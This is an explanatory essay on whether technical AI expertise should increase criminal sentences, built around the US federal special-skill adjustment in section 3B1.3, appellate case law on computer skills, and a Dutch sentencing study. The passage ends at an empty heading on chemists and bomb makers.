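# Should technical AI expertise increase punishment for criminal misuse?

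## How an offender's skill can raise a criminal sentence

Some criminal justice systems punish offenders more heavily when special training or skill helped them commit or hide a crime. The best-developed rule of this kind is in the US federal courts, where judges have applied it to hackers, chemists, pharmacists and bomb makers. The spread of artificial intelligence raises the question of whether the same should apply to people who misuse technical AI expertise, meaning the trained ability to build, modify, fine-tune or deploy AI systems. Fine-tuning a model means training it further on new data to change its behavior. Someone can also commit a crime by typing requests into a commercial chatbot, but that does not require technical AI expertise.

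An offender's expertise can matter at two stages of a criminal case, the decision on guilt and the sentencing. A legislature can make expertise an element of a crime. If Congress made it a crime for a trained AI engineer to strip the safeguards from a model, a prosecutor would have to prove the training to a jury beyond a reasonable doubt, and a defendant without it could not be guilty of that crime. Alternatively, expertise can be an aggravating factor, a fact about the crime or the offender that raises the sentence within the limits set by law. The jury then decides guilt without having to consider the defendant's training, and the judge considers it at sentencing.

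The main US computer-crime statute, section 1030 of title 18 of the US Code, covers seven kinds of conduct, including computer fraud, unauthorized access to information and damage by malicious code. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Primer on Computer Crimes* (2025) describes all seven, and none requires technical ability. A person who gets into a company's server with a password from a sticky note is as guilty as one who wrote a new program to break in. Skill can still help the prosecutor indirectly, as evidence of a guilty mind. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has held that one part of the statute does not cover people who had no notice that they were exceeding their authorized access, and a security professional will find it harder than most to plead ignorance. But a prosecutor can prove the same state of mind without evidence of training.

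The American special-skill rule applies only after conviction. It does not criminalize any conduct, and a judge who uses it still cannot exceed the maximum sentence that Congress set for the offense.

### From a conviction to a range of months

The rule is part of the federal sentencing guidelines, a manual judges use to calculate a recommended range of months in prison from facts about the crime and the offender. The U.S. Sentencing Commission, an independent agency in the judicial branch with seven voting and two nonvoting members, writes the manual (*Annotated 2025 Chapter 1*, 2025).

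Judges work through the manual in a fixed order, described in the Congressional Research Service's *How the Federal Sentencing Guidelines Work*. The judge first finds the guideline for the type of crime, which sets a base offense level. The judge then adds or subtracts levels for circumstances particular to that type of crime, such as the amount of money lost in a fraud. Next, the judge makes adjustments that can apply to almost any crime, based on who the victim was, the defendant's role, and whether the defendant obstructed justice or accepted responsibility. The total is the offense level. The judge separately scores the defendant's past record, which determines one of six criminal history categories, from I (little or no record) to VI.

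The sentencing table lists offense levels 1 to 43 down the side and criminal history categories across the top, and the cell where a defendant's two results meet gives a range in months. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) uses the example of a defendant at level 15 in category III, whose range is 24 to 30 months.

Until 2005, judges had to sentence within that range in most cases. The Supreme Court changed this in *United States v. Booker*. A jury had convicted Freddie Booker of a crack cocaine offense, and the guidelines allowed a sentence of up to 21 years and 10 months based on the verdict alone. The judge then found that Booker had handled another 566 grams and had obstructed justice, which raised the guidelines minimum to 30 years. The constitutional problem, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process*,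 was that judges were raising sentences based on facts (other than prior convictions) that no jury had found and the defendant had not admitted. The Court's remedy was to make the guidelines advisory.

Special skill is exactly this sort of fact. The judge finds it and the jury usually never considers it. The adjustment survived *Booker* because it now moves only a recommendation. Judges must still calculate the range correctly, but they may then sentence above or below it, which lawyers call a variance. (An older route out of the range, the "departure," disappeared from the manual in November 2025.)

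Judges' discretion makes the AI question somewhat less important. They can already go above the range if they think a defendant's training in machine learning made a crime worse, and give that as the reason, or go below it if they think two extra levels are unfair. A new rule on AI would therefore change judges' starting point in every case it covered, but it wouldn't give them a new power.

### The text of section 3B1.3

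Section 3B1.3, as printed in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Abuse of Position of Trust or Use of Special Skill* (2013), adds two offense levels for defendants who used a "special skill" or who betrayed a position of trust, whether public or private. The abuse or skill must have "significantly facilitated the commission or concealment of the offense."

One section contains two adjustments. The abuse-of-trust adjustment applies to people who misuse a position of professional or managerial discretion, such as a bank executive who approves fraudulent loans. The special-skill adjustment does not require a position of trust, so it can apply to a hacker who has no employer and whose victims never relied on them.

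The wording of section 3B1.3 has been stable. The Fourth Circuit (2025) quoted the same operative words in the appeal of an investment fraudster named Brewer, and none of the seven amendments that took effect on November 1, 2026 changed the section or its notes.

Note 4 of the commentary defines a special skill as one that the general public lacks, "usually requiring substantial education, training or licensing" (quoted in Eleventh Circuit, 2017). Its examples are pilots, lawyers, doctors, accountants, chemists and demolition experts. The commentary consists of explanatory notes that the Commission prints beneath each guideline, and its binding force is disputed.

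The definition of a special skill combines how rare the skill is with how people normally acquire it. Because the definition includes the word "usually", formal training is typical but not required, so self-taught people can qualify. The Eleventh Circuit uses a shortcut that relies even more on rarity, treating a skill as special if an "average person off the street" does not have it. Most people cannot fine-tune a language model, so the skill looks special today under that test, but the results of any test tied to ordinary people's abilities will change as those abilities change. None of the six listed occupations involves computers, although courts have applied the adjustment to some computer skills and refused it for others.

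### What the government must show

The elements follow from the text, and it helps to take them in order with an AI case in mind.

The special-skill adjustment applies only to a defendant who has the skill. On its face, the rule covers a skill that "the defendant" used, so it would apply to a machine-learning engineer hired by a fraudster but not to the fraudster, who may still face other increases.

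Section 3B1.3 also requires that the defendant used the skill in the crime. A pharmacist who robs a gas station gets no increase for having a special skill. Nor should an AI researcher who cheats investors with bank statements forged using only an ordinary word processor. The increase depends on the defendant's conduct, so being an AI engineer is not enough to raise a sentence under this section.

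Finally, the skill must have "significantly facilitated" the crime or its concealment, and this element leaves the most room for argument. The defendant in the Eleventh Circuit case contested it, but the appeals court reviewed the trial judge's finding only for clear error. That standard is deferential, so a good deal depends on the judge who first hears the facts. In an abuse-of-trust case, the Eighth Circuit (2024) asked whether the defendant's position had "contributed in some significant way" to the offense or its concealment. This test is easier to meet than one that asks whether the crime would have been impossible otherwise. If courts read the skill half of the section in the same way, an engineer who used their training to speed up a fraud could qualify even if a slower, cruder version would also have worked. Concealment is enough on its own, so the adjustment could also apply to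 someone who stole data by guessing a password and used real expertise only to erase the traces.

The facts supporting an increase under section 3B1.3 must be proved by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that they are more likely than not. This is the ordinary standard for facts under the guidelines, and the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Primer on Aggravating and Mitigating Role Adjustments* (2025) gives it for the neighboring increase for leading a crime. When the Commission wants a higher standard, it states one. The hate crime adjustment, as printed in its *Chapter Three Adjustments* (2023), requires a finding beyond a reasonable doubt, but section 3B1.3 has no such language. A judge who thinks it 55 percent likely that a defendant used specialist knowledge should therefore find that the defendant did, even though a jury could not convict at that level of certainty.

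### When the adjustment does not apply

Section 3B1.3 has two exclusions. To prevent double counting, one bars a judge from applying the section if the guideline for the crime already accounts for the abuse of trust or skill, either in the base offense level or in one of its specific increases.

The guideline for prison escapes used to add two levels if the defendant was a law enforcement or correctional officer. A note barred judges from also adding the section 3B1.3 increase for abuse of trust, since both would have punished the same betrayal. The U.S. Sentencing Commission deleted the officer increase and the note in November 2026 because no judge had applied that increase in five fiscal years. Judges can presumably now apply the section 3B1.3 increase again to a guard who helps a prisoner escape.

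A factor can also be built into the base level, where it is harder to see. Until the same amendments, the manual included an example of a defendant who took $4,000 in kickbacks. The commercial bribery guideline treats that crime as a sophisticated fraud from the start and puts it at level 9. The ordinary fraud guideline also reaches level 9, but only after a separate increase for sophisticated means. Judges who apply section 3B1.3 therefore have to check for skill in both the base level and the separate increases.

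Section 3B1.1 adds two to four levels for organizing, leading, managing or supervising a crime. A judge may combine that increase with a section 3B1.3 increase for abuse of trust, but not with one based only on special skill. So a bank manager who abuses their position and runs the conspiracy can get both increases, while an engineer who builds a criminal group's AI system and also runs the group gets only the increase for running it.

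This result seems odd if expertise makes a crime worse, since an expert who leads the group is arguably its most dangerous member. It suggests that the drafters considered skill the weaker of the two grounds. It also gives the parties a reason to dispute which label applies. In the Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Simpson* (1996), the defendant argued that the trial court had wrongly merged trust and skill when it raised his offense level.

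### What two levels are worth

Take a first offender who commits a computer fraud that costs the victims $800,000. The base offense level is 6. Under the loss table in force since November 2026, a loss of more than $750,000 adds 14 levels, which makes 20. With no other adjustments, the range for a defendant in category I is 33 to 41 months. If the judge finds that the defendant used a special skill, the level becomes 22 and the range 41 to 51 months. That is 8 months more at the bottom and 10 more at the top, or about a quarter. (A real case would probably also include reductions, for pleading guilty and perhaps for having no criminal record.)

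The same two levels have different effects elsewhere in the table. All of these ranges are for category I:

| Level without the adjustment | Range in months | Level with it | Range in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10–16 | 14 | 15–21 |
| 20 | 33–41 | 22 | 41–51 |
| 30 | 97–121 | 32 | 121–151 |

At low offense levels, the two-level adjustment can change the kind of sentence as well as its length. At level 12, the guidelines allow a "split sentence," with at least half the minimum term in prison and the rest on supervised release with community or home confinement, but at level 14 they recommend imprisonment only. At high offense levels, the adjustment adds two or more years.

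In the middle of the table, the range with the adjustment starts where the range without it ends. A judge could sentence the $800,000 fraudster to 41 months with or without the finding of special skill, and the adjustment would have no visible effect on the sentence.

The two-level increase also looks small compared with the increases for harm. The next step in the loss table, for losses above $2 million, adds the same two levels, so in this example using a special skill counts as much as another $1.2 million of loss. The loss table adds up to 30 levels, so in a large fraud the amount lost will determine most of the sentence, regardless of who committed it or how well trained they were.

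### How often judges apply it

In fiscal year 2025, federal judges applied the section 3B1.3 increase to 1,077 of the 61,239 people sentenced with complete information on this point, or 1.8 percent, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Individuals Receiving Chapter Three Guideline Adjustments*. They applied the increase for a leading role to 2,580 people.

The 1,077 cannot be split because the Commission counts abuse of trust and use of special skill in a single row. A longer companion document, the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Chapter Three Adjustments*, lists the same 1,077 under "Abuse of Position of Trust Adjustment," with no mention of skill. That label might reflect a caseload made up mostly of dishonest employees and officials, or it might just be shorthand. The published count shows only that at most 1,077 people received the special-skill adjustment that year,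 and the actual number is probably far lower.

The share has not grown over time either. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Offenders Receiving Each Chapter Three Guideline Adjustment* covers the months just after *Booker*, from January 12 to September 30, 2005, and records 1,022 people with this adjustment, or 2.2 percent. In the twenty years between the two counts, computers became part of almost every kind of crime, but judges did not use section 3B1.3 any more often. I would not put too much weight on this, since the mix of federal cases also changed and a fall in trust cases could have offset a rise in skill cases. Still, I see no sign in these figures that judges have come to use the section as a general response to technical crime.

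### Skill, tool or complexity

Section 3B1.3 is one of several ways to write a rule for AI crime, and lawmakers who want longer sentences have to decide what should trigger them. For example, two people might use cloned voices to trick families into wiring money. One is an engineer who trains the voice model herself, while the other pays for an online service and follows its instructions. Their victims hear equally convincing voices and lose the same amount.

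Under a rule that punishes skill, the engineer gets two more offense levels if her training significantly helped her commit the crime, and the customer gets none. The judge has to examine what the offender knew, how she learned it and how much of it she used in the crime.

A rule that increases punishment for using a tool treats skilled and unskilled offenders alike. Under an AI-use enhancement, which the Justice Department has proposed in one form, the judge needs to find only that the offender used AI. The sentencing guidelines have had similar rules for older technology. One added 8 levels for publishing private information about certain officials in order to threaten them, or 10 if the offender used a computer or an online service to publish it. The U.S. Sentencing Commission removed it in November 2026, along with 25 other provisions, on the grounds that no judge had applied them in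 five fiscal years. The additional two levels would also have distinguished few offenders, because hardly anyone now publishes such information without a computer. An AI-use enhancement could likewise stop distinguishing between offenders if AI becomes as ordinary as the internet.

Under a rule that punishes complexity, the increase depends on the scheme. The sophisticated-means enhancement, which applies mainly to fraud, adds two levels when the conduct was especially complex or intricate. The engineer and the customer could both receive it if they route the money through layers of shell companies and fake accounts, but neither may if each makes a few phone calls and collects the cash, however advanced the voice model. In December 2025 the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2025) proposed two options for reworking these provisions, one of which would have created a general adjustment for sophisticated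 means, section 3C1.5, outside the individual crime guidelines. That adjustment was not among the amendments that took effect in November 2026, so complexity still adds levels only where the guideline for the particular crime provides for it.

The choice between basing a longer sentence on skill, AI use, or complexity matters most for offenders who are simply customers of an AI service. As these services improve, more of the harm may come from people with no special training, and a rule based on skill is designed to exclude them. A rule based on AI use would cover them, but it would also cover everyone else who happened to use AI, including those for whom it made no difference. A rule based on complexity would cover them only if the scheme was intricate, and a judge would have to decide whether a scheme is intricate when the offender typed one sentence and the software did the rest.

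## Which computer skills courts have treated as special

Judges have had to decide by analogy which computer skills resemble those of the pilots, chemists and other professionals on the commentary's list. Federal appeals courts did most of this between 1994 and 2019. Each court covers a region, called a circuit, and its published rulings bind trial judges only there. The nine most important cases involve things like cash machines, satellite cards and a marathon website. None involves AI, but a judge sentencing someone who misused a language model would have little else to start from.

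### Self-taught hackers

The most influential case is the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Petersen* (1996). Justin Tanner Petersen, a hacker with no formal computer training, picked names out of a telephone book, broke into credit bureaus' computers to get those people's details, and ordered credit cards with them. He also broke into the phone company Pacific Bell's computers as part of a scheme to seize a radio station's phone lines so that he and his friends would win its call-in contests. He won $10,000 this way. After his arrest, the FBI gave him an apartment with computers and phone lines so that he could help catch other hackers. He committed more credit card fraud while on bail, admitted it when agents confronted him, and fled during a break in the meeting. While a fugitive, he phoned in two bomb threats to get a finance company's staff out of their building, then wired $150,000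 out of the company.

The trial judge added two levels for special skill, which raised Petersen's sentencing range from 27–33 months to 33–41 months, and sentenced him to 41. The judge accepted that Petersen might not be able to write programs, but found that he knew an extraordinary amount about how computers store information and how their security can fail, and that he could have worked in the security business.

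The appeals court agreed that Petersen's lack of formal training did not prevent it from treating his skills as special, and it thought they were advanced enough to compare with those of pilots and lawyers.

The court found it harder to decide whether hacking was a *legitimate* skill. Ninth Circuit precedent required a legitimate skill that existed before the crime, and the D.C. Circuit had similarly refused to apply the rule to a criminal who simply "bones up on the tricks of his trade." Petersen somewhat resembled that criminal. The Ninth Circuit observed that the rule seems aimed more at a successful programmer who turns to crime than at a thief whose knowledge of alarms might one day get him a job as a security expert. It still upheld the increase, based on fairly thin evidence of lawful work. Petersen had used computers for a private investigation agency in the 1980s, and while on bail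 he had advised companies on keeping hackers out. The court added that a skill can make someone better at victimizing people even if society never invested in teaching it, so the law may need a greater deterrent.

The legitimacy requirement would have an odd effect in AI cases. A former machine-learning engineer who fine-tunes a model to run a scam plainly meets it, but someone who learned fine-tuning from scratch for the scam may not, even if both are equally skilled and do equal harm.

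Later courts quote a footnote more than any other part of the opinion. In it, the judges wrote that computer skills cover a wide spectrum and that only "particularly sophisticated" ones correspond to the Sentencing Commission's examples. They told trial courts to be especially cautious when the defendant had no substantial education, training or license.

Two other circuits also accept self-taught skills, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's primer on computer crimes. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Lavin* (1994), the defendant had no special training in electronics but installed equipment in cash machines that gave him customers' account numbers and let him withdraw their money. In the First Circuit's *United States v. Prochner* (2005), the defendant hacked into websites' order logs, rewrote scripts and downloaded programs that checked whether credit card numbers were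 valid. The court said that a judge can infer from the "nature and extent" of a defendant's skill that he educated himself. Prosecutors therefore don't have to prove when or how he learned. If the same inference applies to AI skills, the quality of a defendant's code could be enough evidence of training.

### Satellite cards, game consoles and network parts

In the other three cases that upheld the adjustment, the skill had more to do with hardware. In *United States v. Brasington* (2002), a one-page ruling, the Fourth Circuit upheld the two-level increase for a DirecTV dealer and installer who altered the microchips in satellite access cards and sold the cards to people who then watched without paying. The court reasoned that the work required sophistication "far beyond that of the ordinary computer user." It found the facts similar to Petersen's and did not ask how Brasington had learned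 to alter the chips.

The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Reichert* (2014) deals more directly with how a skill is learned. Jeffrey Reichert, a truck driver with a high school diploma, soldered chips into game consoles so they could run software the manufacturer had not approved, including pirated games. He sold an undercover agent a modified Nintendo Wii at a $50 profit, and a jury convicted him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans trafficking in tools for getting around copy protection. He argued that he had taught himself the skill through trial and error, how-to books and the internet.

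The court considered how long Reichert had taken to develop his skills and how few people shared them. He had learned to build computers in a vocational program at school and had then modified consoles for almost five years. He moderated an online forum on the subject, where a user praised him as the only person who knew a way around one modification that involved soldering 29 separate wires. His own posts also counted against him because he had warned readers that one kind of chip was not for "normal people." The court conceded that his skills did not match Petersen's, but held that most people of average ability could not easily have duplicated his work.

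The finding had almost no effect on Reichert's sentence. It raised his offense level from 12 to 14, with a range of 15 to 21 months. But the trial judge said he was "getting a tough deal," removed the two levels through a variance, and sentenced him to twelve months and a day.

Michael Kyereme is the only one of these defendants with conventional credentials. He had a degree in information systems, a master's degree, an MBA, and Cisco and Microsoft certifications. He had worked in information technology since 1991. The city of Newark hired him as a contractor to support its computers, and he could order replacement parts from Cisco when something broke. For about five years he reported nonexistent faults and sold the parts Cisco sent, costing the company more than $4 million.

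In the Third Circuit's *United States v. Kyereme* (2010), Kyereme's lawyers argued that he had committed the fraud by email, the most basic computer skill, and that any city employee could have done it. The court disagreed because his training let him describe invented faults in convincing technical language and told him which parts fail often enough that requests for replacements would look routine. The trial judge said he could "talk the talk." The two-level increase raised his sentencing range from 46 to 57 months to 57 to 71 months, and he received 59.

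So a defendant can use a special skill without doing anything technically hard in the crime itself, if what he knows makes the lie believable. An AI engineer who raised money for a fictitious model by giving investors plausible training costs and benchmark scores would be in much the same position as Kyereme. (Now that a chatbot can supply the jargon, the argument that any employee could have done it may be stronger than it was in 2010.)

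### One week with desktop publishing software

Philip Godman counterfeited money by scanning a real banknote, adjusting the colors and changing the serial numbers in Adobe PageMaker, an off-the-shelf page-layout program, and printing each side on ordinary paper with an inkjet printer. He passed one note at a Taco Bell and another at a yard sale, then sold some to a Secret Service agent. A friend had taught him PageMaker in a week, and he had used it to make a catalog for his father's auto parts business.

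In *United States v. Godman* (2000), the trial judge raised Godman's offense level by two, mainly because his counterfeit notes were fairly good and most people could not have made them. The Sixth Circuit accepted that the general public does not share Godman's skills, but it called his effort "amateurish" and threw out the sentence. It said that how hard a skill is to acquire matters more than whether the public shares it. Doctors and accountants need months or years of training, "or the equivalent in self-tutelage," while most people could buy the same software and copy Godman's steps after a little practice. The judges also worried that, because basic computer ability was already so common, the trial court's approach could raise sentences for a great many ordinary crimes.

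Two years later the Ninth Circuit faced a harder case. Kent Aoki Lee, who owned a video rental store in Honolulu, noticed that the Honolulu Marathon's website did not let runners in Japan register online. He registered a similar domain name, copied the official site onto his own server, and added a form in Japanese that charged $165 for a package including the $65 entry fee. Seventeen people tried to sign up. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

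Nobody established how Lee had built the site. The original site's creator testified that Lee could have copied most of it with a consumer program, Microsoft FrontPage 98, and the book *FrontPage 98 for Dummies*. But FrontPage normally leaves an identifying line of code in each file, and Lee's files had none, so he may have copied 130 pages by hand and rebuilt the directory structure. It was also unclear whether he had written the script that collected credit card numbers from scratch, which would have taken real programming expertise, or adapted one from the internet, which would have been much easier. The trial judge made no finding on any of this and added the two levels because Lee was "skilled at accessing and manipulating computer systems," the Ninth Circuit's description of Petersen.

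The increase moved Lee's range from 6–12 months to 10–16 months. The judge could have imposed no prison time under the lower range, but not under the higher one. Because the guidelines still bound judges in 2002, prison was mandatory if copying a website counted as a special skill.

In *United States v. Lee* (2002), the Ninth Circuit reversed, holding that it did not matter whether Lee had copied the website the easy way or the hard way, because neither required skill close to Petersen's. The court also treated rarity and the usual need for substantial training as separate requirements. The training requirement is indispensable because nearly every job involves something that outsiders cannot do, and few judges could do the work of most people who appear before them.

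The court gave the example of an earlier defendant named Harper, who had worked for a bank and for a company that serviced cash machines. She knew that if she made a withdrawal and left the money in the slot, the machine would shut down and a technician would come to open it, giving her and her accomplices a chance to rob it. The Ninth Circuit had refused the increase because this knowledge, though rare, was nothing like expertise in medicine or accounting. An employee of an AI company who knows which requests its abuse monitoring misses is in a similar position, because that knowledge is also rare and valuable to a criminal but may have taken only an afternoon to pick up.

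In a case decided by the Fifth Circuit (2019), Michael Lord and his father exchanged more than $2.6 million for bitcoin without registering the business in time, and Michael also made Xanax pills with a partner who planned to sell them online. The partner called Michael "a very intelligent computer skills set-type person" and testified that Michael handled encryption and the darknet, the part of the internet that people reach through anonymizing software. The trial judge added two levels for Michael's self-taught computer skills, relying on an Eleventh Circuit case about a drug trafficker who had become an expert radio operator.

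Lord replied that people his age generally know computers well, and that anyone can get onto the darknet after a Google search. The court sided with him, but relied mostly on his education and work history. He had left school in tenth grade and later earned an equivalency diploma, had no computer certificate, and had worked only as a movie extra and in the bitcoin business. His skills and his use of them fell well short of Petersen's and Reichert's. In a footnote, the judges limited the ruling to its facts and warned against applying it routinely whenever someone uses internet searches to help commit a crime.

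Winning the appeal did not shorten Lord's sentence. The Fifth Circuit had also struck out a second increase, for maintaining a drug premises, but the trial judge went above the new sentencing range and imposed the same total of 106 months. The Fifth Circuit affirmed that sentence in *United States v. Michael Lord* (2020).

### The working test

| Defendant | Court and year | What he could do | How he learned | Two levels |
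|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyereme | Third Circuit, 2010 | Describe network faults convincingly | Degrees, certificates, a career | Upheld |
| Reichert | Sixth Circuit, 2014 | Modify game consoles | School program, then almost five years of practice | Upheld |
| Petersen | Ninth Circuit, 1996 | Break into corporate systems | Self-taught | Upheld |
| Prochner | First Circuit, 2005 | Break into order logs, rewrite scripts | Self-taught | Upheld |
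| Lavin | Second Circuit, 1994 | Fit devices into cash machines | No special training | Upheld |
| Brasington | Fourth Circuit, 2002 | Alter satellite card chips | Court did not discuss it | Upheld |
| Lord | Fifth Circuit, 2019 | Use encryption and the darknet | Self-taught | Reversed |
| Lee | Ninth Circuit, 2002 | Copy a website and add a form | Unclear, perhaps a beginner's guide | Reversed |
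| Godman | Sixth Circuit, 2000 | Edit scanned banknotes | One week with a friend | Reversed |

The time and effort an ordinary person would need to learn the same thing best explain these results. A week is too little and five years is enough, but no court has said where between them the line falls. Formal training doesn't explain the results, because Kyereme is the only defendant whose degrees and certificates the court relied on, and five others got the increase without them. Nor does the quality of what the defendant produced, since Godman's notes were passable and Lee's site was a near-perfect copy.

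This is somewhat unfair to defendants without degrees. The Ninth Circuit described Petersen's ability as well beyond that of many professional software engineers. A self-taught defendant may therefore have to be better than many professionals before the adjustment applies, while a professional like Kyereme qualifies largely on credentials and work history. If courts applied the same approach to AI, a machine-learning engineer of average ability with a master's degree would probably qualify, but an equally able hobbyist might not.

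These nine appeals are also a poor sample of what happens at sentencing, because they include only defendants who objected and then appealed. Two of them, Brasington's and Kyereme's, ended in rulings that do not bind later courts, even in the same circuit.

### Where the circuits pull apart

Courts disagree most clearly about credentials. The Sixth Circuit asks how hard the skill is to acquire, while the Fifth gives more weight to whether the defendant took a course or earned a certificate. The Fifth has accepted a commercial truck driver's license as proof of a special skill, and also tax preparation learned in a three-month program at H&R Block. Learning to drive a truck is hardly more difficult than learning to run an anonymous business on the darknet, but only truck driving requires a license.

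This split is narrower than it appears. The U.S. Sentencing Commission summarizes Lord's case as holding that self-taught "hacking" skills are not in the same class as a pilot's or a chemist's. That summary overstates the holding, because Lord did not hack into anything. The Fifth Circuit also approved of the results in Petersen's and Reichert's cases, so a real hacker without a diploma might well lose there. Lord would probably have won in the Sixth Circuit too, since installing anonymizing software is about as hard as learning PageMaker.

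Courts also differ on how much a skill's rarity matters. The Eleventh Circuit asks whether an average person off the street has the skill. The Ninth Circuit rejected a similar approach in Lee's case as too open-ended to decide anything. Harper's trick with the cash machine would count as a special skill under the Eleventh Circuit's test, but it has already failed the Ninth Circuit's.

Courts also disagree about what it means to use a skill. In the Third Circuit, defendants use a skill if their skill and credentials were what allowed them to take part in the crime. The Sixth Circuit distinguishes having a professional status from using the skill behind it. The Eleventh followed the Sixth in 2018, holding that a person does not use a skill by refraining from using it. Suppose a company pays a qualified AI auditor to test a model, and she signs a false report without running any tests. She could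 take part in the fraud only because of her qualifications, so the Third Circuit would probably find that she used her skill, while the Eleventh probably would not because she did no auditing.

Appeals courts differ in how closely they check the trial judge's decision. The Third and Sixth Circuits decide for themselves whether a skill is special, while the Ninth reverses only if the trial judge abused their discretion. This difference could matter more than the wording of the test when a technology is new, because two trial judges in the Ninth Circuit could reach opposite conclusions about whether fine-tuning is a special skill and both be affirmed.

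### Security professionals and a Google engineer

People who work in technology can also receive the same two levels under the other half of section 3B1.3, for abuse of trust, regardless of how difficult their conduct was. The U.S. Sentencing Commission gives the example of Miller, an accounts payable clerk who used her company's accounting software to print fraudulent checks. In 2018 the Fifth Circuit upheld the increase because she had substantial discretion and little supervision. In *United States v. Zehrung* (2013), the defendant had entered false claims into a medical billing system that, like Miller's software, was not hard to use. The First Circuit sent the case back because the trial court had not shown that her job involved enough discretion.

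Three recent defendants seem to fit section 3B1.3 well. Companies hire cybersecurity workers like Ryan Goldberg, Kevin Martin and Angelo Martino to respond to ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. In 2023 the three carried out such attacks themselves. Goldberg and Martin attacked five companies and extorted nearly $1.3 million from one of them, according to CyberScoop's *Former incident responders sentenced to 4 years in prison*. Each pleaded guilty to one charge with a 20-year maximum and was sentenced to four years in the spring of 2026. Martino, a ransomware negotiator, pleaded guilty that April to conspiring to commit extortion, according to the Justice Department's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*.

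Prosecutors used language from both halves of the section, skill and trust. The Justice Department wrote in *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced* that all three men had "special skills and experience" in protecting computers. When Goldberg and Martin pleaded guilty, the U.S. attorney in southern Florida said that they had used "trusted access and technical skill," according to the department's *Two Americans Plead Guilty to Targeting Multiple U.S. Victims*. But these are prosecutors' descriptions, not findings by the judge. It is unclear whether the judge added two levels for skill, for trust or for neither. The 48-month sentence doesn't show which, since many combinations of offense level and variance could produce it.

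Each ground would have been open to dispute. The men got the ransomware, and a platform for extorting victims, from a group known as ALPHV BlackCat in exchange for 20 percent of any ransom. Their lawyers could have argued that people without any security training use the same tools, and prosecutors could have argued that the men's years of defending networks made it significantly easier for them to break in. At least seven circuits judge trust from the victim's point of view, so that ground is weak where the victim had no relationship with the men before the attack. It would be stronger for a company that had hired Martino to negotiate.

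The closest case to AI expertise is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets about Google's AI technology. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he intended to help two entities controlled by the Chinese government with an AI supercomputer and custom machine-learning chips. He faced up to 15 years in prison for each espionage count and 10 for each theft count.

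Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement. They put his guideline range at zero to six months, arguing that Google had lost nothing and that prosecutors could not show he meant to cause a financial loss, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). On those figures, the special-skill adjustment would not have changed the range, because thefts of trade secrets start at offense level 6 and a first offender's range stays at zero to six months up to level 8. Ding received nearly a year in prison, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), so the judge either calculated a higher range than the defense did or sentenced him above the range.

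It is also unclear whether section 3B1.3 affected Ding's sentence. His expertise let him judge which files were worth taking, and Kyereme's case suggests that this kind of knowledge can be enough to count as a special skill. The counterargument is that an engineer who copies his employer's documents is mostly exploiting his access. That would fall under the section's abuse-of-trust ground, which requires managerial or professional discretion that an engineer may or may not have. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published appeals ruling on whether training in machine learning is a special skill.

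### What Dutch judges do without a rule

The American cases show when judges may add two levels, but not whether technical skill leads to longer sentences overall. There is some evidence on that from the Netherlands, where judges have wide discretion and the sentencing guidelines are not binding. *Investigating sentence severity with judicial open data* (Hartel, van Wegberg and van Staalduinen, 2021) draws on 25,366 judgments of adult defendants from 2015 to 2020, about 5 percent of the national total, collected from the Dutch courts' public website.

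Researchers wrote a program to search the judgments for computing terms. It classified offenders as having special computing skills if it found a specialist term such as "Bitcoin," "Tor network" or "ransomware," and basic skills if it found only everyday terms such as "internet" or "online." It classified 911 offenders as having special skills. Their share rose from 1.6 percent in 2015 to 5.2 percent in 2020.

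The researchers then used linear regression to predict the length of the prison term from the type and number of offenses, the legal maximum, the offender's age and record, whether there were several victims, and a few other facts. They modeled the logarithm of the sentence, so e raised to a coefficient gives the multiplier on sentence length. The coefficient for special skills was 0.67, a multiplier of about 1.95, so offenders with special skills received sentences about 95 percent longer than otherwise similar offenders with no sign of computer skills. With a standard error of 0.10, the plausible range is roughly 60 to 140 percent. Offenders with basic skills received sentences about 16 percent longer (a coefficient of 0.15). By comparison, repeat offenders received sentences 12 percent longer.

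An effect that large would far exceed the American adjustment, which adds about a quarter in the middle of the sentencing table. But the study's program in effect detected crimes that involved certain technologies, rather than skill. It would have recorded Michael Lord as having special skills because he sold bitcoin and knew how to use the darknet, though the Fifth Circuit held that he had none. It might have rated Kyereme only "basic" from his emails about broken network parts. Some of the crimes it detected are also worse for other reasons. The term "large-scale" appeared in 30.8 percent of the judgments with special skills and in 5.8 percent of the rest. Hartel and colleagues think this helps explain the longer sentences, because technology acts as a "crime multiplier," but their regression had no measure of the amount of money stolen or drugs sold, so some of the 95 percent may reflect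 bigger crimes.

The data have other weaknesses. Dutch courts mostly publish serious cases, and violent offenses made up 31.6 percent of the sample, compared with 9.7 percent nationally. Missing information reduced the regression sample to 4,674 judgments. The researchers checked the year of birth, legal basis and decision by hand in a sample of 275 judgments, but did not check the skill variable. The full model explained 39 percent of the variation in sentences, compared with 60 percent in an earlier Dutch study that had access to richer files.

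The researchers also suggest that a judge who knows little about computers may overestimate or underestimate how dangerous a technical offender is. Their regression cannot test this, but if they are right, some of the extra time could reflect the judge's unfamiliarity with the technology. American judges who decide without a checklist whether fine-tuning is "particularly sophisticated" could then make the same mistake.

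## How courts have treated chemists, pharmacists and bomb makers

The commentary to section 3B1.3 names chemists and demolition experts as examples of people with special skills, whereas judges have had to classify computer skills by analogy. In cases about dangerous science, the parties therefore seldom dispute that chemistry is a special skill, and instead argue over whether the defendant had that skill and whether it helped with the crime. The Third Circuit requires a separate finding on each point before a judge may add the two levels.

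### The microbiologist

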